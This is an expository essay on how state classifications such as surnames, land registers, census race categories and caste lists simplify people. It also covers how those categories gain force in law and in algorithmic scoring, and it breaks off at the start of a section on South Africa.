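# How state categories simplify people, and how those categories gain force in algorithmic systems

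## Legibility, simplification and the parts of a machine learning pipeline

States sort the people they govern into a small number of official categories, which they define for their forms, statistics or laws. Examples include citizen or foreigner, married or single, a race on a census form, and a caste on a certificate. Officials use these categories to count a population, tax it, draft soldiers from it and decide who may claim which rights. Public agencies and companies now build predictive software from databases that contain many of the same categories, so a distinction that a clerk once wrote into a ledger can help decide whose benefit claim is reviewed further.

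The best-known account of why states classify people is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the Yale political scientist James C. Scott. Scott wrote that officials seek "legibility", meaning that they can read what they need to know about a population or a place from records, without local knowledge. He had originally set out to study why states so often treat nomads, hill farmers and vagrants as a nuisance. He came to see the repeated campaigns to settle such people as attempts to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. Early modern rulers did these things crudely because they knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or whereabouts. The French crown in the seventeenth century had no reliable way to tell what a district could pay, so it sold offices, extracted forced loans and billeted troops on towns.

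### Surnames, land registers and other simplifications

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name. Within a village, a given name was usually enough, and people who shared one were distinguished by a trade or a father's name. A tax collector from outside had more trouble telling people apart, since about 90 percent of English men shared six Christian names. If a man gave no second name, the clerk made one up, and many of the men on the rolls probably never learned what the clerk had written. When Florence attempted a census of people and property in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott treats these differences as a rough measure of the state's reach. Wealth could also explain part of the pattern, since the families with fixed surnames were mostly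 those who owned property.

The Philippines are a clearer example, because the Spanish colonial government imposed surnames there in a few years, a process that took centuries in Europe. In November 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Spanish surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials gave each town a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns ended up with names beginning with the same letter. Clavería expected to spend up to 20,000 pesos and to gain 100,000 or 200,000 a year in revenue. He also expected people to ignore their new names, so teachers had to forbid pupils to use any other name, and priests and officials had to reject any petition, deed or application without the official one. Scott suspects that the rule about documents had more effect than the rule about schools, because few children attended school. Local officials sent in incomplete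 lists, and an attempted census in 1872 failed completely, but by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos had names from the catalogue.

Land was harder to record than names. Scott describes a composite village, based on customs he encountered in Southeast Asia, where families farm plots that the community reallocates every seven years. After the main harvest, anyone may graze animals on the plots. If a storm fells a tree, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the immediate neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. A tax office can do very little with these arrangements. It wants one owner for each parcel and gets one from a cadastral map, a survey of all landholdings keyed to a register of the people who owe tax on them.

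Scott calls this step simplification, which means reducing many-sided social facts to the few attributes that an institution records. A cadastral map records boundaries, area and the taxpayer's name but omits the grazing, gleaning and firewood on which the poorest families may depend. Under the permanent settlement of land revenue in colonial India, taxpayers became full owners with rights to sell and bequeath the land, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to it.

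Censuses simplify people in the same way. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban urged Louis XIV to order an annual count, so that the king could review the condition of his realm from his own office in an hour. In Scott's account, officials produce such a count by choosing a unit or code, classifying every case by it, and adding up the results. They record what serves their purposes. Nineteenth-century Prussian officials, for example, recorded the age and sex of migrants but not their religion or race, because they were concerned about draft dodgers. The people who compile such figures generally know that a category like "gainfully employed" is arbitrary, given how varied working lives are, but once the category exists, officials treat everyone in it as alike.

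Scott uses forestry as his model for the whole process. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony, under pressure to forecast timber revenue, learned to estimate a forest from a sample plot. Assistants walked through the plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, tagged every tree and then counted the nails they had left. Tables built around a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, converted the count into saleable wood. The tables left out fodder, medicinal bark and kindling. Foresters then replanted forests to resemble the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine of a single age in straight rows. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, but later ones did worse. Scott quotes one estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss of production after two or three generations of pure spruce, and he traces most of the damage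 to the radical simplicity of the planting, which impoverished the soil and suited pests.

Records also omit local skill. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that people gain through repeated practice in changing conditions and can seldom write down in full. A freighter captain hands the ship to a local pilot outside a major port because the pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbour. Formal schemes depend on such knowledge more than their designers tend to admit, which is why workers can almost halt a factory by following every rule exactly.

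### Maps and the power behind them

Scott compared all these devices to abridged maps. He wrote that, when allied with state power, such maps "would enable much of the reality they depicted to be remade". A land register, for example, creates a system of ownership because courts and police treat its entries as law. Later in the book, he wrote that the power to transform lies "not in the map" but with the people who deploy it. Clavería's catalogue gained its force when officials refused any deed that did not use the words it listed.

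Some of the remaking happens without anyone ordering it. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate size. Peasants responded by building and altering their homes to have as few openings as possible, which Scott says affected rural health for more than a century. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the related case in which people change in response to how others classify them, and so change the class. Reality also never matches the record completely. After the land reforms of the early twentieth century, some Russian peasants registered consolidated farms on paper but kept ploughing their scattered strips.

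Legible populations are common and catastrophes much less so, which means that legibility alone cannot explain the famines and forced resettlements that occupy most of the book. Scott names four conditions, and holds that a full-fledged disaster needs all of them:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which is his phrase for the simplifications above;
- a high-modernist ideology, meaning an overconfident faith that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
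- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry the design out;
- a civil society too weak to resist.

Only the administrative ordering concerns how the state simplifies society. The other conditions concern who holds power, what they want to do, and whether anybody can stop them. Scott draws his evidence mostly from disasters he selected, including Soviet collectivisation and the forced movement of Tanzanian farmers into villages. Because he does not systematically compare them with equally legible societies that came to no harm, his list is a persuasive reading of those cases but does not prove that each condition is necessary.

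One episode in the book complicates the division between map and power. In May 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The office drew on compulsory registration, the business register and an exceptionally thorough population register. The authorities used the map and the lists of residents to round up the city's Jews, and eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott argues that the Nazis supplied the purpose and Dutch records the means, and that the same records could in principle have been used to feed those people. He is right about motive, but his point explains less about the scale of the harm, because an occupier with the same purpose and a poor register would have found fewer people, more slowly.

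### What legibility protects

Scott thought that people sometimes benefit from being visible to the state. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which gives each group the information they need. But several other towns also have a Durham Road, so the state's name, Route 77, makes it easier for help to find someone bleeding after a crash.

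The book says that citizenship and social welfare also depend on simplifications, which are as vital to freedom as they are to a would-be despot. A state can vaccinate everyone only if it can find them. Before the French Revolution, a lord could raise his grain rents by a quarter by insisting on heaped bushels where custom allowed level ones, and ordinary people petitioned for a single measure to protect themselves. The metric system arrived together with the legal equality of citizens, and Scott calls them parts of one "emancipatory simplification". He also doesn't idealise the customary village. In a severe famine, the village he describes stops feeding wives who have not yet borne children and sends them back to where they were born.

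The economist J. Bradford DeLong pressed this side of the argument harder in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010). In 542, the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, received a letter from a tenant called Anoup, who had lost his cattle and could not repay a loan. Anoup called himself a "wretched slave", though he was legally free. The emperor could not see into Apion's estates, and Anoup was at Apion's mercy. DeLong concluded that a state must be able to see society to curb local strongmen, but that this ability offers no protection against the state's own fits of terror. He conceded that nobody knows what Anoup thought. A single letter cannot establish how tenants fared in general, but it is enough to refute the assumption that being hidden from the state protects the weak.

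DeLong (1999) made a different complaint in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of the book. He argued that Scott was largely repeating Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who held that central planners can never gather the scattered knowledge of people on the spot, and that Scott was reluctant to acknowledge the debt. DeLong thought Scott was reluctant because he wanted to blame markets as well as states. Scott had written that his conclusions apply equally to standardisation by large companies, a claim DeLong called "undemonstrated". DeLong saw mētis throughout modern business, even in the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan, and argued that firms that try to eliminate the need for such skill usually fail and lose ground to firms that value it.

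When companies hold the databases, it matters whether they can do what states do. In the magazine exchange collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, two contributors argued that the difference is coercion. Timothy B. Lee, a technology policy scholar, pointed out that internet addresses are as standardised as any land register, yet people adopted them because they were useful and could still decline to say who they were. Jacob T. Levy, a political theorist, allowed that a high price for land presses its owner to sell, but found this morally very different from the pressure that the Union Army put on American Indians. On their view, what matters is enforcement, which means attaching consequences to a classification so that the person classified cannot ignore it. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. Another contributor, the economist Donald J. Boudreaux, noted that American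 lenders identify borrowers by their Social Security numbers. No one uses force to make people give a bank that number, but a person who wants a loan will find it hard to refuse.

### From record to decision

Scott wrote about surveyors and clerks, and others, including the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, have applied his ideas to software. After Scott's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, compared the planners of the 1960s with Silicon Valley founders who believed that algorithms would make society more efficient and harmonious. Exploring this comparison in detail requires a few technical terms. In machine learning, a computer uses past examples to derive a rule for making predictions, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The sequence of steps from the raw data to the decision is called a pipeline.

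An imaginary town pays a housing benefit to 10,000 households and wants to find out which of them it is overpaying. It records each household as one row in a table. The application form offers three household types: single, couple and other. A grandmother who is raising her grandson and letting a room to a lodger ticks "other". "Other" is a residual category, meaning it holds everyone the named categories do not fit.

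The town's analysts pick features from the records, which are the input variables the model will use to make its prediction. They choose the household type, the number of times the household moved in the past two years, and whether its income is irregular. They also need labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. The town has labels for the 1,000 households that its inspectors checked in earlier years, each marked "overpaid" or "correct". Each label records what an inspector wrote down, so a deliberate lie and the town's own clerical error can both appear as "overpaid".

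During training, a program tries out different weights for the features and keeps those that best reproduce the labels. Suppose it settles on

*z* = −3 + 0.8 × (moves) + 1.2 × (irregular income) + 0.5 × (household type is "other"),

where each of the last two features counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1, which the town reads as the probability of an overpayment. Three households come out as follows.

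| Household | Moves | Irregular income | Type | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with steady wages | 0 | no | couple | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Couple with casual work | 2 | yes | couple | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Grandmother, grandson and lodger | 2 | yes | other | 0.3 | 0.57 |

A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the value above which the system flags a person for suspicion, checking or action. With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags the grandmother but not the couple with casual work, and the only difference between them is a box on a form. The threshold doesn't have to be set in training. Officials can choose it, perhaps based on how many cases their inspectors can handle. If the system flags 400 households with an average score of 0.6, and the scores are accurate, about 240 are receiving too much and 160 are not. A lower threshold would catch more overpayments but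 also flag more people who had done nothing wrong.

Much of this is Scott's simplification with arithmetic added. Any two households with the same three values receive the same score, whatever their neighbours know about them. A caseworker might know that the grandmother moved twice because two landlords in a row sold the building, but the table has no column for that. The score differs from the land register in how its rules are set. A surveyor's office decides in advance what counts as a parcel, whereas the 0.5 added for "other" was calculated from the old inspections, without anyone in the town choosing it. Farrell observes that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, fit neither side of Scott's contrast, since they are neither explicit rules nor mētis. He leaves open whether they will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

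The last step is the action. The town might send each flagged household a letter asking it to confirm its details within a month, send an inspector, or stop the payment the same day and demand back two years' money. The records, the model, the score and the threshold would be the same in each case. The 160 households flagged by mistake would spend an hour dealing with the letter, but could lose their homes if the payment stopped.

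That contrast seems to favour the view that power produces the effects, but the example also shows that the categories matter. If the town adds a box for grandparents raising children, gives it no weight, and leaves the rest of the formula alone, the grandmother's score falls to 0.45, and even the harshest policy no longer applies to her. The town's authority determines what happens to the people whom the form and the model single out. In a real system of this kind, how much of the harm or benefit comes from the form and the model, and how much from the authority behind them?

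## How a census turns people into categories

Somebody decided that the form in the imaginary town would have three household types. A national census requires more such decisions. Officials choose the questions and the answer options, and decide what to do with people who fit none of them. They then turn written answers into codes, fill in missing answers and merge small categories into larger ones for publication. The United States is a good example because its officials publish most of their rules and have changed them often.

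### The question and the list of options

Every American census since the first, in 1790, has included race, but the categories and questions have changed. Jensen and Jones point out in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that the 1930 form listed "Mexican" as a race, while the full census had no question on Hispanic origin until 1980.

The political scientist Melissa Nobles examines the reasons for such changes in *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), a history of racial categories in the American and Brazilian censuses. The American census added "mulatto" in 1850 at the urging of a southern physician who wanted data on the supposed ill effects of racial mixture. By 1930 the Census Bureau had dropped the category and was instructing enumerators, who went door to door, to record anyone with any Black ancestry as "Negro", much as southern segregation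 laws did. Nobles argues that censuses help to create the racial categories they appear to record. These examples support her argument, at least for the years when enumerators decided a household's race.

In 1970 the bureau moved fully to postal forms and began to rely on people to classify themselves. They still choose from categories set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that approves federal forms. OMB issued Statistical Policy Directive 15 in 1977 to give all agencies the same racial and ethnic categories, so that figures from different federal datasets could be compared (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). In the preamble, OMB warned readers not to treat the categories as "scientific or anthropological in nature" (quoted in Starr and Pao, *The Multiracial Complication*, 2024, citing Nobles).

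The 1977 directive allowed one race per person. In the 1990s a campaign of a few thousand people, led mostly by white women married to Black men, asked for a multiracial category so that their children would not have to choose. Civil rights groups objected that it would reduce the single-race counts and weaken the enforcement of civil rights law, while Newt Gingrich and other Republicans supported the proposal. As a compromise, officials let people mark one or more races from 2000, but for legal purposes the government would count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of that minority. Only about 2 percent of the population marked more than one race that year, so few people had reason to dispute the arrangement.

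OMB revised the directive again in March 2024. The three versions compare as follows.

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Separate questions on race and ethnicity preferred | Separate questions preferred | One combined question |
| Races | White; Black; American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian or Pacific Islander | As in 1977, but with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders apart from Asians | As in 1997, in a single list with the two groups below |
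| Hispanic or Latino | An ethnicity, of any race | An ethnicity, of any race | A category in the list |
| Middle Eastern or North African | Part of White | Part of White | A category in the list |
| More than one race | No | Yes | Yes |

### "Some other race" and the 2024 revision

Directive 15 has no residual category, but the census form does because Congress requires one. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the National Academies' outside evaluation of the count, reports that after a proposal to delete "some other race" from the 2010 form, Congress used spending bills to bar funding for any collection of census race data that left out that option.

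The 2020 census counted 8.4 percent of the population as "some other race" alone, more than the 6.0 percent it counted as Asian alone and a larger share than residual categories usually have. Most of these people were Hispanic. The form first asked whether a person was Hispanic and then asked for a race from a list that did not include "Hispanic", and about 40 percent of Hispanic people have typically chosen "some other race". This two-question format produced much of the 8.4 percent. When the bureau ran a large test of a single combined question in 2015, the share of people who were "some other race" alone fell to 0.3 percent.

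The combined question also moves people between the other categories. About 70 percent of Hispanic respondents in the test chose only "Hispanic", and Starr and Pao report that 19 percent were white alone, compared with about half under the older format. Only 1.3 percent were Black alone. Some researchers worry that the change will make Afro-Latinos harder to find in the statistics. The combined question also makes the meaning of "two or more" unclear, because a person who ticks "Hispanic" and "White" has given two answers but, under the old definitions, named only one race.

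With the new Middle Eastern or North African category, people of Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian descent are no longer classified as white by default. The number of people in the category depends on whom officials count. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 ranging from 3.1 million to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers treat ancestry, race and language. A tick-box lets people classify themselves, but those who tick it may not be the same people an ancestry question would identify.

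OMB had considered both changes in 2016 but never approved them, and at the end of 2017 the bureau announced that it would keep the old format for 2020. The 2024 revision has now stalled in a similar way. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) has given agencies until March 28, 2027, a year and a half after the original date, to submit plans for adopting it, and until September 2029 to change their forms. In December 2025 the bureau proposed using the combined question in its 2027 American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual sample survey. The next official notice, in May, left the plan out without explanation, according to The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026). Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the bureau's 2026 field test in Alabama and South Carolina used the 2020 questions, according to Michigan Public's *Trump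 officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). OMB has not withdrawn the 2024 standard, although the administration has said it is reconsidering the changes.

The dispute over formats may not matter for the next census, because in September 2026 the Census Bureau published a draft rule under which it would stop asking about race and ethnicity in 2030. The bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count whose constitutional purpose is to divide seats in Congress among the states "should be colorblind", and calls race an immaterial personal characteristic. The rule would also exclude noncitizens without a green card from the population figures used to divide those seats. Critics reply that without the race question, officials would lack the data they use to draw voting districts and enforce the Voting Rights Act.

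People had submitted 149,928 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes. The bureau must send its list of topics to Congress, which has the final say, by April 1, 2027. Even if the proposal succeeds, the categories would survive, because schools and health departments can keep recording race on their own forms. But researchers would have to compare those records with sample surveys instead of a full count.

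### Written answers and the multiracial jump

On the 2020 form, the U.S. Census Bureau for the first time added write-in lines under "White" and "Black or African American", and asked people to print their origins as well as mark a race. The number of written answers to the race question rose from almost 38 million in 2010 to almost 336 million in 2020.

The Census Bureau gives each written answer a number from a code list, a step it calls coding, because nobody can tabulate 336 million pieces of free text. *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) describes how this worked in 2010, when the bureau kept only the first 30 characters of an answer and assigned at most two codes per line. If someone wrote "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American", the record broke off after "Po", and neither Portuguese nor African American received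 a code. When an answer to the race question named more than two groups, coders gave priority to races, so a person who wrote Cuban, Thai and Filipino counted as Asian only, although Cuban came first.

For 2020 the bureau kept up to 200 characters of each written answer and coded up to six groups from left to right. It also merged its lists for race and Hispanic origin, so coders could recognise a group wherever a person wrote it. A person who wrote Cuban, Thai and Filipino now counted as Asian and "some other race".

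The bureau then used the codes to decide which races to record. It kept every box a person had marked and added another race if its code list assigned a written answer to it. Under the 1997 standard, Hispanic groups are not races, so the bureau put any Hispanic answer to the race question under "some other race". Someone who marked only "White" and wrote "Argentinean" underneath was therefore recorded as both white and "some other race". The 2010 form had no line under "White", so the same person would have been recorded as white alone. The reclassification depended on OMB's rule that Hispanic is not a race, the bureau's new writing line, and the bureau's decision to let a written origin add a race, none of which the respondent chose.

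Other rules worked the same way. "Jamaican" counted as Black wherever a person wrote it. Someone who answered "No, not Hispanic" but wrote "Mexican" under race was classified as Hispanic.

The share of Americans counted as having two or more races rose from 2.9 percent in the 2010 census to 10.2 percent in 2020, or from 9.0 million people to 33.8 million. Hispanic people accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. The Census Bureau's press release announced growth of 276 percent, and newspapers reported a multiracial boom. The American Community Survey (ACS) helps show how much of the increase came from changes to the form and coding, because the bureau used the old versions for the survey in 2019 and the new ones in 2020. The National Academies compared the figures from those two years.

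| Percentage of the population | 2010 census (old rules) | 2019 ACS (old rules) | 2020 ACS (new rules) | 2020 census (new rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.7 | 61.6 |
| Some other race alone | 6.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Two or more races | 2.9 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Under the old rules, the multiracial share rose by half a percentage point in nine years, then more than tripled in one year when the rules changed. At the 2019 share, the 2020 census would have counted about 11 million multiracial people.

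Starr and Pao attribute most of the jump to the new method and call the boom "largely a statistical illusion". They argue partly from age. Births to parents of different races are rising, and young people might be more willing to call themselves mixed, so a real change should appear mostly among the young. But between 2010 and 2020 the multiracial count grew most among people aged 65 or over, by almost 700 percent, and a change in how people identify is unlikely to explain that pattern.

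The bureau has not released the full answers, so nobody outside it can see whom it recoded. Starr and Pao compared the 2019 and 2021 rounds of the ACS, which has a separate question on ancestry, and used the ancestry answers as a stand-in for what people had written under race. They skipped 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted the survey. Among Hispanic people, the white-alone group shrank by around two thirds between the two rounds, while the group recorded as white and "some other race" grew roughly eightfold. They also looked at people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which have long had white minorities. The numbers are small, but many of these people also moved out of "white alone", in their case to "black and white", because the bureau treated African origins as Black.

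Their third case concerns Native Americans. In 2019 the largest subgroup of people recorded as Native had also given a Native ancestry. By 2021 the largest subgroup was recorded as both white and Native and had given no Native ancestry. The ancestry question is an imperfect stand-in, because the ACS data include only two ancestries per person, while the bureau coded up to six origins under race. If someone wrote English, German and Cherokee for both questions, the data could omit Cherokee under ancestry but include it under race.

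The bureau says it wanted to capture more fully how people identify, and that its tests had supported the new design. Shortly before the release, it warned that the figures would reflect better questions and coding as well as demographic change. But it never said how large each part was, and it has not run a sample of the 2020 answers through the 2010 rules. The National Academies therefore concluded that how much the new method contributed is unknown, though they thought the one-year change in the American Community Survey suggested it played a major role.

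The bureau's defence is convincing for the answers it used to discard. There was no good reason to stop reading at the thirtieth character, or to ignore "Cuban" because "Thai" and "Filipino" came after it. The case for adding a race that someone did not mark is much weaker. The form asked people to print their origins, so a woman who marks "White" and writes "Argentinean" has not said that she belongs to two races. The bureau could have stored her written answer as detail and left her race as she marked it. Some of the 33.8 million may have used the new lines to report a mixed identity they already had, but there is strong evidence that the method produced most of the increase.

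### Missing answers and merged classes

Many people leave race blank or never return the form. Filling in these missing answers is called imputation. The bureau imputed race for 9.2 percent of people in 2020, up from 4.1 percent in 2010. The rate fell to 2.8 percent among people who answered for their own household. Where an enumerator had to collect the information, it rose from 3.7 to 29.0 percent. In many of those cases the household was absent, so the enumerator asked someone else, such as a neighbour, who often did not know. Race was missing from 41 percent of these reports.

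To fill in a missing race, the bureau first looks for information close to the person. It may use a race written under the Hispanic-origin question, the person's answer in an earlier census or survey, or the race of someone else in the household. If all of these fail, it copies the race and Hispanic origin of a neighbour. About 14 percent of the people whom enumerators counted in 2020 got their race this way. Copying from a neighbour works worst on mixed streets, where neighbours are less likely to resemble one another. The ordinary tables don't distinguish filled-in answers from reported ones. Low-income areas return fewer forms, so filled-in answers are probably more common there.

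The Census Bureau then combines many of the hundreds of codes for detailed answers before it publishes anything. According to the bureau's notice, its proposed new list gives Sardinian and Sicilian their own codes within the range for Italian. The main race tables count Italian under White without listing it separately. The six racial headings of the 2020 census allow 63 possible answers, of which 57 combine two or more races, and the headline figures put all 57 into one row. That row groups people who are Asian and white with people who are Black and Native American, so it is nearly useless for most questions about how people live.

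Birth and death records have often lacked a "some other race" category, so the Census Bureau makes a modified census file in which everybody belongs to a named race. If a person chose only "some other race", the bureau assigns them the race of a donor, someone in the household or neighbourhood with the same answer on Hispanic origin. If a person chose both white and "some other race", it deletes the second. The National Academies report that 61.6 percent of Americans were white alone in the 2020 census as published, and that a rough reallocation of "some other race" raises the figure to 74.4 percent. The figure was 75.9 percent in the bureau's official population estimates for the same year, which carried forward the racial mix of the 2010 census.

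One agency thus published two figures for the white share of the population, 14 percentage points apart. Neither is a mistake, since each follows its own rules for classifying the same kinds of people. But people who use the tables seldom see those rules. They use the figures as denominators for birth and death rates, to weight opinion polls, or to guess the race of people who never stated it. The bureau also adds random noise to the counts for small places to protect confidentiality, so a town's figure for a small group may be far from the true number.

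### India's open question and France's missing one

India has handled the list of options in nearly the opposite way. Colonial censuses, in Punjab and elsewhere, classified the whole population by caste, and the last full count was in 1931. Since independence, census officials have separately counted only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the historically excluded communities that the constitution protects. In April 2025 the cabinet decided to record everyone's caste again in the census. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reported that enumeration would begin on September 1, 2026 in Ladakh and other snow-bound areas, and in 2027 in the rest of the country.

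Enumerators have no list of castes for the general caste question and record each person's answer word for word. *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026) describes objections to this method, which the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh called "deliberately flawed". A 2011 government survey also had no list, and Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, said that officials could not sort the answers into meaningful numbers. Sen puts the number of castes and sub-castes at more than 4 million. He would have preferred a single column with four options: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, Other Backward Classes and others.

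Other Backward Classes (OBC) covers many varied communities with a claim to reserved government jobs and university places. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, stresses that it is an administrative category. To count its members, officials will therefore have to match millions of spellings to castes, and then castes to the government's lists. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, expects them to fail and the people the new count was supposed to make visible to stay hidden. An open question lets people use their own words, which is an improvement on Sen's four boxes, but it also delays classification until after the public has answered, when fewer people are watching. The OBC Federation of India asked the Supreme Court to order a ready-made menu of castes, but the court refused in October, calling the matter a policy decision (The New Indian Express, *SC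 declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027*, 2026).

The same court has asked the government how it will identify false claims of caste. According to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census* (2026), a Delhi activist had petitioned for officials to check each answer against documents. A few false answers matter little in statistical use, where the data only describe groups, but they would matter a great deal in administrative use, where officials decide about a named person. Indians normally prove their caste with a certificate, not a census return, but the 2027 questionnaire also covers passport, voter and national identity numbers. A former deputy registrar general told Ranjan that some of the questions may serve a population register instead of the census. In *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026), Chandramouli, who ran the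 2011 census, wants legislation to settle who may collect and use caste data, and why. His worry seems justified when the form ties a caste to an identity number.

The French census does not ask about race or ethnic origin, so it needs no list of categories for them. A 1978 data protection law forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions that include some research under safeguards. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, held that studies of diversity could use objective facts but could not rest on ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. Supporters of the ban also remember that the Vichy government registered Jews during the Second World War, as Dutch officials did in the registers used to make the Amsterdam map.

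The French statistics office asks about birthplace and nationality. It defines an immigrant as a person born abroad without French nationality, so a naturalised citizen still counts as an immigrant. Since 2025 the census form has also included an optional question about parents' birthplaces. These facts are easier to verify than race, and nobody has to choose an ethnic label. But after a generation or two, they no longer show that a family came from abroad. The census does not distinguish a Black woman born in Lyon to parents born there from a white neighbour with the same family history, so its data cannot show whether employers turn her down more often.

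## How categories take hold when law attaches consequences to them

An American who ticks a race on the census form neither gains nor loses anything by it. The Census Bureau adds her answer to a total, and no landlord or police officer sees it. A category begins to matter in daily life when a law makes rights depend on it, such as the right to buy a field or live on a certain street. This gives people a reason to care which category they belong to and officials a reason to check.

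In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) describes a looping effect, in which people change in response to being classified. He calls them "moving targets" because by the time experts have described them, they are no longer quite the same. His mildest example comes from ancient Persia, where kings sorted their subjects into peoples and received tribute from each. Craftsmen made finer goods every year to present at court, which changed what the court believed about their people. Tax collectors and recruiting officers, he adds, "firm up the classifications". Hacking then sets race and ethnicity aside. He was mainly interested in sciences such as psychiatry, and he considered the imperial sorting of peoples "in the end very much a matter of brute power". His account leaves open how looping works when the police enforce the category.

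The other idea is torque, which is Bowker and Star's term in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) for the twisting of a life when a formal classification does not match a person's history, memberships or location. Looping describes a change in the class, while torque describes the strain on one person. That strain depends on how much else the classification controls. Being filed under the wrong surname by a library is annoying, but a person whom a government files under the wrong race may have to leave home.

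### Caste and land in colonial Punjab

The effect of a reward on a category is easiest to measure in Punjab, a province of British India. By the end of the nineteenth century, officials there worried that indebted farmers were losing their land to moneylenders from the towns. The army recruited heavily among the province's landowning castes, and the government feared a rural revolt. It responded with the Punjab Alienation of Land Act, which came into force in June 1901. Under the Act, officials listed certain castes as "agricultural tribes", whose members could sell or mortgage land only to other members. Because the listed castes owned most of the land, outsiders could buy very little. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who received plots in the canal colonies, where new irrigation had turned some six million acres of near-desert into farmland.

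*Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan 2013) uses the colonial census to test whether people changed caste in response. Census officials had tabulated castes by district since well before the Act, so the figures cover the same groups before and after membership carried a reward. The paper follows 86 caste groups from 1881 to 1921, 24 of which were on the list in at least one district. To keep the groups comparable over time, Cassan traced hundreds of name changes and merged some castes.

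A direct comparison of listed and unlisted castes would mislead, because the unlisted castes had been growing slightly faster before the Act. Cassan therefore asked whether the difference in growth changed after 1901. In its simplest form, his model is

growth = *a* + *b* × (listed) + *c* × (after 1901) + *d* × (listed and after 1901),

where growth is the change in the logarithm of a caste's population over ten years, which is roughly its percentage growth. The important number is *d*, the shift in the gap between the two groups once the Act was in force. If nobody had switched caste and the two groups had otherwise kept their earlier difference in growth, *d* would be about zero. His estimates lie between 0.075 and 0.080, so the gap moved by about 8 percentage points per decade in favour of the listed castes.

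That figure double-counts people who switched, since moving from an unlisted to a listed caste shrinks one group and enlarges the other. The two groups were about the same size, so a shift of 8 points means around 4 percent of the unlisted population switched per decade, or 8 percent over twenty years. Cassan's fuller calculation gives 656,177 people by 1921, or 7.5 percent of the unlisted castes.

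Plague, malaria and influenza killed millions of people in these decades and could have hit the unlisted castes harder. Cassan checked this using the Princely States, neighbouring territories under local rulers that had the same diseases but were not covered by the Act. The gap there did not move towards the listed castes. Measured against the Princely States, the shift in the British districts was even larger, at 10 to 13 points, although the district-level estimates are much less precise. No similar shift occurred around 1891 or 1911. The result holds even under the extreme assumption that every newcomer belonged to a listed caste and every emigrant to an unlisted one. The effect was up to three times as large in districts whose residents could get canal land.

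This is strong evidence that the Act changed the caste people reported, but it is harder to tell what the change meant to them. Officials at the time described individuals who had made some money and got themselves recorded under a listed name, and whole communities that applied to change their names. Others kept their caste and used a listed farmer as a front to hold the land. Cassan cannot follow individuals from one census to the next, and he claims to show only that people manipulated their reported caste, not that their identity changed.

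The census had no connection with the officials who ran the Act, so lying to a census-taker did not help anyone get land. This suggests that more than fraud was going on. Cassan concludes that his figure is, if anything, too low, because it misses people who lied only when they could gain from it. Some of the people he counted may have begun to use the new name everywhere, which is how a looping effect would start. Or they may have doubted that the government kept its files separate.

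### Race classification in South Africa

A Punjabi family that stayed off the list had trouble buying land, but its members could marry, travel and send their children to school as before. In South Africa after 1950, all of these depended on a person's official race.

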